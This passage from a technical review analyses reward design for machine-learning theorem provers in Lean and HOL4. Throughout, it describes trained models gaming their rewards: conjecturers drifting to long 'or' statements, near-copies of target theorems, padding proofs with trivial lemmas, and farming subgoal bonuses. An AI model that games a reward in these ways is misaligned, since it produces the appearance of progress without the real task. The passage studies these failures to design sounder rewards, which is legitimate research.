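*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) applied the idea to propositional logic. Its formal system has three axioms and one rule, which derives Y from X and "X implies Y". In each attempt, the program takes up to seven actions, each of which either puts an axiom on a stack or applies the rule to the top two formulas. Whenever the stack holds a single formula, that formula is a theorem and the actions so far are its proof. The program adds the theorem to its list of future goals and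 trains on the proof, even if it was trying to prove a different theorem.

In this set-up, every attempt proves a trivial theorem in one step, because the first action has to put an axiom (or, later, a known theorem) on the stack. A bonus for each proved theorem would reward this every time. Ota and colleagues avoid the problem by using no reward. As in ProD-RL, each theorem is its own training example, so the trivial ones waste effort but don't reward the model for producing them. The program picks future goals from its list at random, regardless of difficulty.

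Ota and colleagues are more selective about which theorems enter a library of lemmas. Later proof attempts can use any lemma in the library in a single action. They first discard special cases, such as "(A implies B) implies (A implies B)", which is a special case of "A implies A". They then score the remaining theorems by the model's success rate at proving them again, and add those with the lowest scores first. As in the earlier estimates for gaps, the success rate includes one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A theorem that the model has never tried to prove again therefore scores 1/2, one failure in one attempt gives 1/3, and eight failures in eight attempts give 1/10, so a theorem needs repeated failures to rank near the top.

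Over about 1.2 million attempts, the program found tens of thousands of theorems and put 38 of them in the library. Its discoveries included nine of 30 textbook problems (30%). GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved about 23% of the 30 problems at its highest reasoning setting, with only one attempt at each. Ota and colleagues use this result to show that the problems are hard in this system, not that their program is better than GPT-5.

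Testing whether the library helps another model is more informative. Adding the 38 theorems to the prompt raised the success rates of GPT-4o and GPT-5. One of the useful theorems is the second axiom with an unnecessary assumption D inserted in the middle. GPT-5 used it to prove "A implies (not A implies B)", which it had failed to prove without the library. So a lemma's appearance is an unreliable guide to its usefulness. The test only compared having the library with not having it, so it doesn't show that rarely reproved theorems make better lemmas than randomly chosen ones.

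The number of theorems found is also a poor measure of progress. Chen and Li (2026) prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that, under certain assumptions, self-play can make the number of provable theorems grow exponentially. They point out that these theorems could all be closely related, such as increasingly complicated arithmetic problems. They propose instead counting all the theorems within a few steps of one that the prover can prove. Two theorems are one step apart only if every prover of a given type has similar success rates on both. After many variations on a theorem, another adds little to this count because the earlier ones already cover most of the theorems near it.

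### Rewarding a low pass rate

STP and the library ranking suggest giving more partial credit to statements that the prover proves less often. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a conjecturer trains on such a reward for a long time. In their method, SGS, the conjecturer sees an unsolved theorem from a set of 3,323 and writes a simpler statement that should help to prove it. The prover makes eight attempts at the new statement. The difficulty reward is 1 − s, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeed, but it is 0 if none succeed or if s is among the highest 30% in the batch. Another copy of the model, called the Guide, scores the statement's relevance and clarity, and SGS multiplies this score by the difficulty reward.

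Without the Guide, the conjecturer eventually learned to write long statements joined by "or". Such statements made up less than 10% of the original theorems but nearly 100% of the conjectures late in training, and the conclusions grew to almost ten times the original length. The prover solved more of these conjectures than of those written with the Guide, but it solved fewer of the original theorems.

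The reward probably favours "or" statements because the conjecturer can easily make them moderately difficult. A proof needs only one of the clauses, but the prover has to find one it can prove. If it can prove only one of ten clauses and picks at random, it succeeds a tenth of the time and the conjecturer receives a reward of 0.9. The difficulty comes from searching for that clause and is unrelated to the original theorem.

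STP's length filter is meant to catch statements like these, but it always removes the same share of conjectures, so if nearly every conjecture is a long "or" statement, about four fifths of them survive. Bailey and colleagues also ran STP on their theorems, and SGS overtook it after about a million generations.

The collapse reduced the solve rate less than the change in the conjectures might suggest. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate how many theorems each version would eventually solve, and got 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so this 1.6-point difference is not much larger than the uncertainty. But the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training, and both versions did much better than reinforcement learning on the original theorems alone.

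In another version, the conjecturer wrote about a random area of mathematics without seeing an unsolved theorem. It also had no Guide, so its only reward was for difficulty. It produced many hard, provable statements, but the prover did no better than without any conjectures, so in this experiment a low pass rate alone did not make conjectures useful for training. Most of the gain came from showing the conjecturer what the prover was trying to prove.

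Some further evidence suggests that relevant conjectures helped. SGS solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, although it also ran for about twice as long. As the prover got closer to solving a theorem, it trained on more of the conjectures written for that theorem. We would expect this if the conjectures helped, but also if the prover were getting better at everything.

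A pass-rate reward also depends on how the prover trains. With CISPO, a method related to GRPO, the prover's output became so uniform that it solved most problems either every time or never. Almost no conjecture then earned a difficulty reward, and the conjecturer stopped learning.

### Rewarding a link to the target theorem

The Guide uses a language model to score each conjecture, giving 0 to 5 points for relevance, up to 2 for a simple conclusion, and 1 for having no unnecessary assumptions. A very complicated conclusion reduces the whole score to 0. A trivial, unrelated lemma gets 0 for relevance, and so does a copy of the target theorem, even with renamed variables.

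Because the program adds these points together, irrelevant statements can still score fairly well. A copy with a simple conclusion gets 3 out of 8. An unrelated lemma that isn't trivial gets 4, including 1 for relevance. If the prover succeeds on it once in eight attempts, its reward is 4 × 7/8 = 3.5. A directly useful lemma gets 7, including 4 for relevance, but if the prover succeeds on it five times in eight, its reward is 7 × 3/8 ≈ 2.6, which is lower than the unrelated lemma's. Multiplying the difficulty reward by the relevance points alone would reverse the order, giving 0.9 for the unrelated lemma and 1.5 for the useful one.

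The rubric also took manual work. Bailey and colleagues looked for flaws in the conjectures from a long test run, then told the Guide to give conjectures with those flaws lower scores. They expect harder problems to need a Guide that learns during training.

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the judge with a calculation based on how training on a proof changes the prover's parameters. A conjecture earns a high reward if training on its proof would change them in nearly the same direction as training on the proof of the theorem it came from. In this experiment, the prover had already solved those original theorems. Copying the theorem was the best way to earn the reward, and the conjecturer soon learned to do it. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near-copies, many with only the names changed. With a reward for difficulty alone, fewer than 1% were near-copies.

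To discourage copying, the developers multiplied the reward by one minus the symbol overlap between the two statements. Training then solved as many theorems as it had with the difficulty reward, using 40% fewer GPU-hours, though they ran each method only once. Symbol overlap is a weak test for restatements. In the earlier example, "8 divides n² − 1" and "there is an integer m with n² − 1 = 8m" share about six of 14 symbols in their Lean conclusions, so the second would keep more than half its reward if the program compared only the conclusions.

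In a coding experiment, the conjecturer couldn't copy the problems that defined the target direction because it never saw them. In that experiment, *CompassPlay* scored 1.5 points higher than a difficulty reward on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics. With lemmas, the target can't be hidden, because a prover has to see the root theorem to prove it. Any partial credit for resembling the root theorem therefore encourages restatements.

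### Applying the rules to lemmas in one proof

STP's pass-rate limits give mixed results when applied to the lemmas of a single proof. The table uses made-up pass rates for the theorem that 8 divides n² − 1 for odd n, and ignores STP's other filters:

| Lemma | Pass rate | Credit for proposing it | Proof used for training |
|---|---:|---|---|
| n is odd | 1 | No | No |
| n² is at least 0 | 1 | No | No |
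| k(k + 1) is even | 0.6 | No | No |
| The sum of the first n cubes is a perfect square | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| There is an integer m with n² − 1 = 8m | 0.001 | Only if an attempt succeeds | Only if an attempt succeeds |

The rule eliminates the restated hypothesis and the easy side lemma. The one-gap decomposition also gains little, because its lemma earns credit only once the prover has proved it, and the root theorem then follows at once. But the rule rewards the hard side lemma about cubes and gives no credit for the useful lemma about k(k + 1).

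The useful lemma does not earn the reward because decomposition is supposed to make the pieces easy. A conjecturer should find statements at the edge of the prover's ability, whereas a prover splitting up a theorem should find lemmas well within it. Rewarding low pass rates would therefore push the prover away from good decompositions, which is the opposite of what the product and the minimum do.

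A pass-rate limit is safer for choosing which lemma proofs to train on. It would remove most of the trivial lemmas that ProD-RL collects from broken proofs, without rewarding the prover for proposing hard ones. However, the prover would have to attempt every lemma many times. Counting the operators in a statement, as Goedel-Code-Prover does, takes much less compute, but a long "or" statement would count as difficult even if it were easy to prove.

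Relevance also means something different in self-play. STP aims to produce a better prover in general, so a conjecture can be useful without helping to prove any particular theorem. A side lemma in a failed proof can also teach the prover, but it uses up part of an attempt meant to prove the root theorem. Bailey and colleagues' work is closer to the lemma case because it starts from unsolved theorems. However, their prover attempts the original theorem without the conjecture as a known fact, so the conjecture helps only as practice.

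A relevance score like the Guide's may be most useful for broken proofs, where ProD-RL's filter for unnecessary lemmas can't run. Any test of such a score would have to be long, because without the Guide, Bailey and colleagues' conjecturer started to produce many more solvable but useless statements only after about four million generations. If a prover doesn't pad its proofs in a short experiment, that is therefore weak evidence that it wouldn't learn to pad them later.

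## Experiments that credit closed goals and sound steps within one attempt

Measuring how hard a lemma is takes many attempts at proving it. Getting feedback on a single attempt from a proof assistant takes less computation. The assistant shows how many goals remain open after each tactic and, when a proof fails, where the errors are. Several groups have based rewards on this feedback, with mixed results.

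### TacticZero

*TacticZero* (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021) trained a small neural network, without human-written proofs, to prove theorems in HOL4, a proof assistant from the same family as Isabelle. At each step, the agent picks a set of open goals that would prove the theorem if all were proved, then applies a tactic to the first goal in the set. It can return to an older set if the newest one looks unpromising. An attempt ends when the agent proves the theorem or after 50 steps.

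Successes were rare at first, so the agent also earned small rewards along the way:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---:|
| A tactic creates new subgoals | 0.1 |
| A tactic solves a subgoal | 0.2 |
| Any other result, such as an error or no change | −0.1 |
| The agent proves a theorem that it already proves more often than average | 5 |
| The agent proves any other theorem | 15 |
| The attempt fails | −5 |

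Pointless steps can increase the total reward. The paper explains backtracking using the subgoal "p implies that q implies p", which a simplification tactic proves in one step for a reward of 0.2. The agent could instead split the subgoal into a case where p is true and a case where p is false, then simplify each case. This takes three steps and earns 0.5.

If the agent alternates between splitting a goal in two and solving one of the halves, after 50 steps it has made 25 splits and solved 25 subgoals, and one goal is still open. Without a penalty for failure, this attempt would earn 7.5, more than the 5 for proving an easy theorem. Wu and colleagues added the penalty to discourage the agent from collecting rewards for progress that doesn't lead to a proof. The table compares attempts under the full scheme. The last column applies the discount used in training, which makes each step count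 1% less than the one before.

| Attempt | Total | Discounted total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Proves an easy theorem in one step | 5 | 5 |
| Splits and solves for 48 steps, then proves the same theorem | 12.2 | 8.8 |
| Splits and solves for 50 steps and fails | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Makes no progress for 50 steps and fails | −10 | −7.0 |

The penalty is just large enough that every failed attempt scores below an immediate proof. The most a failed attempt could earn is 4.9, by creating 50 subgoals in one step and solving 49 of them. But the penalty doesn't change how failed attempts rank against each other, so on a theorem that the agent can't prove, training still favors attempts that solve many subgoals over those that solve few. The scheme also rewards the agent for delaying a proof that it could finish at once.

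The agent had few ways to exploit this. It could use only nine tactics, and their arguments had to be existing library theorems or variables from the goal. It could not state a lemma of its own, such as a restatement of "n is odd" or the claim that n² is at least 0, so every subgoal came from applying a tactic to the theorem or to an earlier subgoal. Wu and colleagues point out that repeating a tactic on the same goal eventually changes nothing and incurs a penalty of 0.1. The remaining exploits were unnecessary case splits and attempts that solve the easy subgoals but leave the hard one open, such as an induction with only the base case proved.

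The same restriction limits what the agent can prove. In the thesis *Learning Systems for Interactive Theorem Proving*, lead developer Wu (2023) lists the "cut-formula problem" as one of the challenges arising from TacticZero. In logic, a cut formula is an intermediate statement that a proof introduces and then uses, so the problem is presumably that the agent does not invent lemmas.

The theorems came from HOL4's core library, and all had proofs that used only the nine tactics. Given ten seconds for each, TacticZero proved 132 of the 268 test theorems. Even with a learned method for choosing relevant library theorems, three established automatic provers together proved 112. When Wu and colleagues replaced the agent's learned search strategy with fixed ones but kept its trained choice of tactics, it proved between 79 and 116 theorems.

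The experiment did not include an agent trained without the subgoal rewards or one trained without the failure penalty, so it shows that a prover can learn under such a scheme, but not that the scheme helped. Retraining on earlier proofs may have mattered as much. Whenever the agent failed on a theorem it had proved before, the program trained it again on one of its recent proofs, which also makes up for rare successes.

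### Counting open goals in Lean

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* applies a goal count to a language model that writes whole Lean proofs. If a tactic starts with $g_{\text{before}}$ open goals and leaves $g_{\text{after}}$, its score is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{g_{\text{after}}}{g_{\text{before}}}\right).$$

For example, one proof that 8 divides n² − 1 for odd n splits the theorem into four cases, in which n leaves remainder 1, 3, 5 or 7 on division by 8. Another uses the lemma that k(k + 1) is even. The table is for a program that scores the tactics inside a `have` separately.

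| Step | Goals before | Goals after | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Split the theorem into four cases | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Prove the first case | 4 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Prove the last remaining case | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State the lemma "k(k + 1) is even" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prove that lemma | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prove "n is odd" from the hypothesis h | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Splitting the theorem or stating a useful lemma earns no credit, although these are the steps that need an idea. Closing the only visible goal earns the full score, however easy the goal is, so proving a restated hypothesis earns as much as proving the evenness lemma.

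The score also depends on the proof's layout. If the model proves the four cases one after another from the full list, the closing steps earn 2.08 in total. If it puts each case under its own bullet, Lean shows one goal at a time and the same four steps earn 4.

The paper gives the formula for one tactic but does not explain how the scores combine over a proof. If they are summed, each trivial lemma adds a point. If they are averaged, each trivial lemma adds a 0 for its statement and a 1 for its proof, which raises any average below 0.5. In the paper's example, a short proof about moving a line down three units, Lean lists four steps and only the last closes a goal, so the average is 0.25. One trivial lemma would raise it to 0.33.

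The developers combined this score with two others:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} + \lambda_1 R_{\text{tactic count}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{automation}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{goals}}.$$

Only complete proofs earn these bonuses, so the formula gives no partial credit in the sense used here.

The developers tested each score in a separate run, with its weight λ set to 1. The run with the goal score did worst, solving 67.2% of miniF2F, compared with 68.4% for the plain reward and 63.1% before training. They concluded that fine-grained rewards had not produced favorable results, although they still think the idea deserves more work. For their main model, they kept the success-or-failure reward and a small reward for correct formatting.

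The choice of training problems left little room for a denser reward to help. The developers kept only statements that the model had proved in one to four of eight trial attempts, then sampled 24 attempts per statement during training. Even at a success rate of 1/8, all 24 attempts fail only 4% of the time.

The goal score could also do harm in the groups that remained. Suppose a failed attempt earns 0 and a successful one earns 1, plus 1 for each goal it closes. In a group of 24, 12 attempts fail, six succeed with short proofs that close one goal, and six succeed with longer proofs that close six. The short proofs earn 2 and the long ones earn 7, so the mean is 2.25. Because the short proofs fall below the mean, training would make them less likely, although they are correct.

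Lean's reports were more useful as text. The main model, which reads Lean's error messages and then revises its proof, reached 68.4%. The same starting model trained without this feedback reached 65.5%, or about seven fewer problems. Some of the difference probably comes from the second try the revising model gets at test time.

### Scoring one tactic at a time

A goal count can also score each tactic separately, without summing scores over the attempt. Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025) trained a prover called LeanListener this way in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*. At each step of a human-written proof, the model proposes eight tactics and Lean tries each one. GRPO then compares these eight tactics as a group.

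An invalid tactic scores 0, while a valid one gets a score that rises smoothly with the number of goals it removes. Closing a goal scores about 1.95, leaving the number unchanged scores 1.39, and splitting one goal into two scores 0.95. The model can't gain by repeatedly opening and closing goals, because scores aren't added up across steps. However, a split scores lower than any valid step that leaves the count unchanged, even if the proof depends on that split.

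The gain was small. The share of theorems proved rose from 52.76% to 53.21% on a benchmark drawn from Lean's libraries, and from 40.86% to 41.11% on a harder selection.

Rajaee and colleagues also tried rewarding validity alone, by training on pairs of valid and invalid tactics. One version increased the share of valid tactics among the model's top eight from 40.8% to 44.8%, but the share of theorems proved fell from 52.8% to 50.9%. All six versions with this reward proved fewer theorems than the original model. Rajaee and colleagues suspect that longer tactics happened to be valid more often in the training pairs, so the model learned to write long tactics that weren't necessarily useful. The training method changed along with the reward, so the comparison doesn't prove that counting goals made the difference.

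### A smaller penalty for sound steps

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use validity in a more cautious way. Their program splits each attempt into tactics and looks up which of them caused errors in Lean. They call a tactic locally sound if Lean accepts it, even if goals remain open afterwards. Each tactic then gets a score φ:

- 1 if the whole proof succeeds
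- −0.05 if the proof fails and the tactic comes before the first error
- −0.1 if the proof fails and the tactic is the first error or comes after it

The last rule applies even to later tactics that Lean accepts. Kim and Yun don't count these tactics as valid reasoning because the model wrote them to continue a broken proof.

The tactic scores supplement the ordinary GRPO advantage, which every token of the attempt still gets. The first token of each tactic also gets φ − μ, where μ is the share of attempts in the group that succeeded. Kim and Yun sampled four attempts per theorem, which gives the following values for the extra term:

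| Complete proofs among the four | Tactic in a complete proof | Sound tactic in a failed proof | Tactic at or after the first error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.55 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.80 | −0.85 |

When all four attempts fail, the usual advantage is zero and the tactic scores provide the only signal. A sound step in a failed proof never earns a positive amount. Its partial credit is a 0.05 reduction in the penalty.

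### Credit for a trivial `have`

A restatement such as `have a1 : Odd n := h` is locally sound. If the proof later fails, the line gets −0.05 when every attempt in the group failed, and a larger penalty otherwise. Adding more such lines can't make up for the failure, as it could if each proved lemma earned a bonus. The term φ − μ isn't divided by the standard deviation, so GRPO doesn't magnify the difference of 0.05.

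A weak incentive to write trivial steps remains. At some point in a hard proof, the model may sometimes write a trivial `have`, which gets −0.05, and sometimes try the real next step, which usually causes an error and gets −0.1. Only the difference between these values matters on average, so training shifts probability towards the trivial line. The same thing can happen at the next step, and the model could learn to keep postponing the difficult part. A single complete proof in the group easily outweighs this effect, because each of its tactics gets an extra 0.75 on top of the usual advantage. The risk is therefore greatest on theorems that the model never proves.

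Kim and Yun give an example of this weakness. Problem 1 of the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad is to find all functions f on the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. The trained model wrote nine `have` lines that apply this equation to particular numbers, such as a = 0 and b = 1. It simplified them and then called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic, which can't handle the unknown function. The call to `omega` got the error penalty, while the nine lines counted as sound. Kim and Yun acknowledge that their scores don't reflect the lack of real progress before the error.

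The nine lines are special cases of a hypothesis, so they are close to restatements. But people also usually start on such equations by substituting values. A filter that rejected every special case of a hypothesis would also reject the useful substitutions, which keep a variable, for example a = 0 with b arbitrary.

The method can't easily teach the model which lemmas to state, because the extra credit falls on the first token of a tactic. For a lemma, that token is normally `have`, whether the statement after it is "n is odd" or "k(k + 1) is even". In a complete proof, an unused `have` gets the same extra credit as a necessary one.

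Kim and Yun found no sign that the model padded its proofs, since their average length stayed stable during training. But the run was short, with 10,000 theorems and about 40,000 attempts if the model saw each theorem once. In the self-play experiment by Bailey and colleagues, useless statements took over only after about four million generations.

### Benchmark results and ablations

The main experiment started from the 7-billion-parameter Lean model that Dong and Ma had trained with STP. The table gives the percentage of problems that each version proved within 32 and 64 attempts:

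| Training | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Success or failure only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| With tactic scores | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Same penalty for sound and broken tactics | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| No first-error rule | 56.4 | 58.2 | 17.4 | 18.3 |
| Mean not subtracted from tactic scores | 56.7 | 57.4 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
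| Tactic scores summed over later steps | 55.3 | 57.5 | 18.1 | 18.6 |

On miniF2F, the tactic scores improved results by 1.3 to 1.4 points over the success-or-failure reward, or about three problems. On ProofNet, the gain was about two problems at 32 attempts and none at 64. A second model, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, gained between 0.4 and 1.0 points in each of the four tests. The gains are consistent in direction but small, and the results appear to come from one training run per version.

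The version with equal penalties is the most informative about partial credit because it gives none for sound steps. It scores every tactic in a failed proof −0.1, so φ depends only on whether the whole proof succeeded. This version still kept most of the gain on miniF2F and did slightly better than the full method at 32 attempts, but it solved one or two fewer problems on ProofNet.

Most of the improvement on miniF2F therefore seems to come from other parts of the method. The tactic term strengthens the signal for success where the model chooses a tactic. It also penalizes attempts when the whole group fails, much like the fixed baseline that Nie and colleagues used on word problems. Neither effect depends on Lean distinguishing sound steps from broken ones.

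The position of the credit made a difference of similar size. Kim and Yun scored 59.2% on miniF2F at 64 attempts with the credit on a tactic's first token, 57.8% with it spread over all the tactic's tokens, and 57.5% with it on the last token. Their explanation is that the first token usually names the tactic and so determines how the proof continues.

Summing the scores over later steps removed the gain on miniF2F, and Kim and Yun report that it made training unstable. The result agrees with *Stop Summation*, which attributes reward hacking in informal reasoning to summed step rewards. Every tactic in a complete proof scores 1, so with plain sums the first step of a 20-step proof gets ten times as much credit as the first step of a two-step proof.

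### Bonuses that cancel out

TacticZero's agent could profit from opening and closing subgoals because it earned something for both. Kim and Yun discuss a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell that describes bonuses without this flaw. Give every unfinished proof s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and let the bonus for a step from s to s′ be

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount. Under the theorem's conditions, adding this bonus doesn't change which policies are best.

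For example, if the potential is −0.2 per open goal and there is no discount, splitting one goal into two gives a reward of −0.2 and closing a goal gives 0.2. Under this scheme, the 50-step attempt that received 7.5 from TacticZero's step rewards would receive 0. The Leanabell-Prover-V2 formula doesn't cancel such gains, because it raises the negative score for a split to 0.

Without a discount, the bonuses in an attempt add up to the final potential minus the initial one. For the shaping theorem to hold, the final potential must be the same whether the attempt succeeds or fails. Every attempt at a given theorem then receives the same total bonus, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean. A bonus of this kind can therefore help only if the training algorithm gives credit to individual steps.

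Kim and Yun suggest that the ideal potential is the chance of completing the proof from the current point. Restating a hypothesis would then earn about 0, since it hardly changes that chance, and a fatal error would erase all the credit earned so far. Estimating the chance takes many attempts or a value model, so they use their fixed scores as a rough substitute.

The paper also shows how to write the scores of any one attempt as differences in potential, but any list of numbers can be written this way. The theorem requires a single potential for each unfinished proof, but under the paper's scores the same opening line earns 1 if the proof later succeeds and −0.05 if it fails. The paper doesn't claim that the theorem's guarantee applies to its method.

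### Why the results differ

The results of the two experiments with language models that write whole proofs may not conflict. The model in *Leanabell-Prover-V2* solved about three fewer miniF2F problems with the goal score, and Kim and Yun's model solved about three more with tactic scores. Differences this small could come from chance in training.

If the difference is real, the number of attempts per theorem is a likely reason. For a theorem with a success rate of 1/8, all 24 attempts in a Leanabell-Prover-V2 group fail 4% of the time, while all four in a group of Kim and Yun fail 59% of the time, so an additional signal had much more room to help in Kim and Yun's experiment. Their method also produces a signal when every attempt fails, whereas the goal score applies only to complete proofs.

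The rewards also differed in size. The goal score had a weight of 1, equal to the reward for success, and could change which complete proofs training favored. The rewards for a sound step and a broken step differed by only 0.05, which limits both the benefit and the harm.

Leanabell-Prover-V2 reasons at length in ordinary language before it writes Lean code, and the goal score raises or lowers the advantage of every token in the output, including the reasoning. Kim and Yun's models write only Lean code, so the program can attach credit to the exact point where the model chose a tactic. Kim and Yun leave open how to design such rewards for a model that reasons at length first.

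TacticZero is harder to compare because its agent started with no knowledge of proofs. Rewards for solving subgoals may matter more at that stage than for a language model that already proves over half of miniF2F. TacticZero is the only one of these systems that gave a positive reward for subgoals solved during a failed attempt, and its agent couldn't invent lemmas. None of these experiments tested the combination most open to padding, in which a model chooses its own lemmas and receives a positive reward for proving them even when the whole proof fails.

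## A computed difficulty score as the reward for decomposition: Goedel-Code-Prover

Kim and Yun's tactic scores can't easily teach a model which lemmas to state. *Goedel-Code-Prover*, released in March 2026 and later revised, describes a reward for that choice. The model proposes a decomposition, and a program scores it, mostly by counting operators, before anyone tries to prove the lemmas. The scoring requires no extra proof attempts and, unlike the reward in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, no language model to judge the difficulty.

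Goedel-Code-Prover addresses code verification, where the root theorem states that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The running example is a program that finds the one integer that appears once in a list where every other integer appears twice. For [2, 1, 3, 2, 3], it returns 1. The root theorem states that the list isn't empty, that the returned number occurs once, and that every other number in the list occurs twice.

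A single model with 8 billion parameters works in two stages. It first splits the theorem into lemmas, splitting those again where necessary. It then tries to prove each remaining lemma, using Lean's error messages to revise its attempts.

### The validity gate

A decomposition has to pass three checks to earn anything:

- The model must derive the root theorem from the lemmas, and Lean must accept the derivation.
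- The derivation must mention every lemma.
- No lemma may fail a random search for counterexamples, which tries up to 1,000 inputs.

A false lemma trivially passes the first check, local correctness. The counterexample search, quickcheck, is meant to prevent this. The developers' example of a useless lemma is that a list is empty and has a positive length. Almost any input refutes it, and one counterexample is enough to discard the whole decomposition.

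Without this search, the statement "False" would earn the highest possible score on every problem, because it implies every theorem and its operator count is zero.

Random testing catches crude cases like this one but can miss subtler ones. A lemma that fails on one input in 10,000 passes 1,000 random trials about 90% of the time. A lemma that fails only for very long lists could pass every time if the program samples short ones. Inputs that violate a lemma's hypotheses don't test it, and few random lists have exactly one unrepeated element and two copies of everything else. Trying values of m can confirm a statement of the form "there is an integer m such that ..." but can never refute it.

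### Counting operators

Let d(G) be the number of operators in a statement G. The count includes logical operators, such as "and", "implies" and "for all", and program operators, such as addition or taking the length of a list. It leaves out variables and type annotations. For lemmas $L_1, \ldots, L_k$, the program combines the counts with a function called LogSumExp:

$$\bar d = T \log \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{d(L_i)/T}.$$

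The score is then

$$S = v \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\bar d}{d(G)}\right),$$

where v is 1 if the decomposition passes the gate and 0 if it doesn't.

LogSumExp is a soft maximum. It is at least the largest count and exceeds it by at most T log k, where the temperature T controls how much the other lemmas matter. The score therefore depends mainly on the longest lemma, much as the minimum rule depends on the lemma least likely to be proved.

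In the developers' example, the root theorem has 18 operators. One lemma, with seven, states that filtering the list for the returned number leaves a single element. The other, with eight, states that every other number occurs exactly twice. At T = 1,

$$\bar d = \log(e^7 + e^8) \approx 8.31, \qquad S \approx 1 - \frac{8.31}{18} \approx 0.54.$$

The ordinary maximum would give 0.56. The developers chose the soft version because some improvements leave the ordinary one unchanged. If two lemmas have eight operators each and the model simplifies one to four, the largest count is still eight, but the soft maximum falls from 8.69 to 8.02, so the score rises from 0.52 to 0.55.

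This decomposition is easier to find than you would expect from its score. The two lemmas are close to the second and third claims of the root theorem, and a standard tactic automatically separates claims joined by "and". The finished proof uses six lemmas and more than 130 lines. One of the lemmas is an induction over the part of the list the program has yet to search, which is closer to the content of the theorem. The score gives a good deal of credit for the split before this work is done.

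### Restatements and padding

The table scores several decompositions of a theorem with 18 operators, at T = 1. All are assumed to pass the gate.

| Decomposition | Operators in each lemma | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| The developers' example | 7, 8 | 0.538 |
| The same, with nine trivial lemmas | 7, 8 and nine 2s | 0.537 |
| The two lemmas joined by "and" | 16 | 0.111 |
| A restatement of the theorem | 18 | 0 |
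| The restatement, with nine trivial lemmas | 18 and nine 2s | 0 |

The one-gap decomposition gets a reward of 0 because its lemma is as long as the theorem. Adding trivial lemmas doesn't change this. They push the soft maximum slightly above 18, which makes the result negative, and the floor sets it to 0. Under a reward for the proved fraction of lemmas, the last row would have received 0.9β.

Padding a good decomposition lowers its score slightly at T = 1 and much more at higher temperatures. At T = 5, the developers' example scores 0.39, and adding the nine trivial lemmas reduces this to 0.14. But a high temperature also penalizes proofs that really need many lemmas.

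The rule that the derivation must mention every lemma adds little to this protection, since a model can satisfy it by mentioning a lemma in a pointless step. A reward for the fraction of lemmas proved encourages merging two hard lemmas, but doing so here loses most of the score.

The floor at zero gives a restatement the same reward as a decomposition that Lean rejects, so GRPO doesn't reinforce the restatement even when all the other attempts in its group fail.

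A decomposition that reduces difficulty only slightly can still get a large advantage. Suppose seven of the eight decompositions in a group fail the gate, and the eighth has one lemma with 17 operators. The eighth scores only 0.06, but after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its advantage is √7, or about 2.6. A score of 0.54 would give it the same advantage. The size of the score affects training only when at least two decompositions in a group score above zero.

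### Training decomposition and proof together

The model also has to learn to prove lemmas, and the reward for that is binary. According to the developers, simply adding the two rewards lets the gradients from decomposition dominate, and the model stops improving at proofs.

The reason is that the two tasks produce a signal at very different rates. If half of the proposed decompositions pass the gate, all eight in a group fail only 0.4% of the time. Those that pass usually have different scores, so nearly every group produces an update. If the model has a 1% chance of proving a hard lemma, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time, and the group then produces no update. Because both tasks use the same parameters, most of the changes to the model would come from decomposition.

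The developers therefore use reinforcement learning only for decomposition. For proofs, the model learns by imitation from successful examples, which always give a signal. The combined objective is

$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\, J_{\text{SFT}},$$

where the second term rewards the model for reproducing accepted proofs and λ is 0.08. As *Goedel-Code-Prover* explains, the model attempts each lemma first. A larger commercial model steps in only if it fails a set number of times. The lemmas also join the pool of training problems, so the model later practises splitting and proving them as theorems in their own right.

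This arrangement combines several kinds of partial credit. The score rewards the choice of lemmas, imitating the accepted proofs gives credit for proving them, and the lemma statements provide new problems. Combining them makes the results harder to interpret, since any improvement during this stage could come from the operator count, the imitated proofs or the new problems.

### Predicting which theorems get proved

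The developers report that the score predicts success on Verina, a benchmark of 189 introductory programming problems, with an AUROC of 0.903. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen proved problem has a higher score than a randomly chosen unproved one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They also found that problems with higher scores were proved more often in their training set.

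This correlation is strong, but it is measured across different theorems. An easy theorem is probably both easier to split into short lemmas and easier to prove. During training and search, the score is used to choose between decompositions of the same theorem, and a high AUROC across theorems doesn't show that it is reliable for that.

Some of the correlation may also come from the gate. A theorem for which the model never finds a valid decomposition scores 0 and will usually remain unproved, whatever its operator count. False theorems could also raise the correlation. On Verina, the prover proved 130 problems and its counterexample search disproved another 23, leaving 36 undecided. If the AUROC includes the 23 false theorems with scores of 0, it would fall to about 0.84 without them, and the score would still be a useful predictor.

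The gate has plenty to reject:

| Benchmark | Runs with a refuted lemma | Steps rejected because the derivation failed |
|---|---:|---:|
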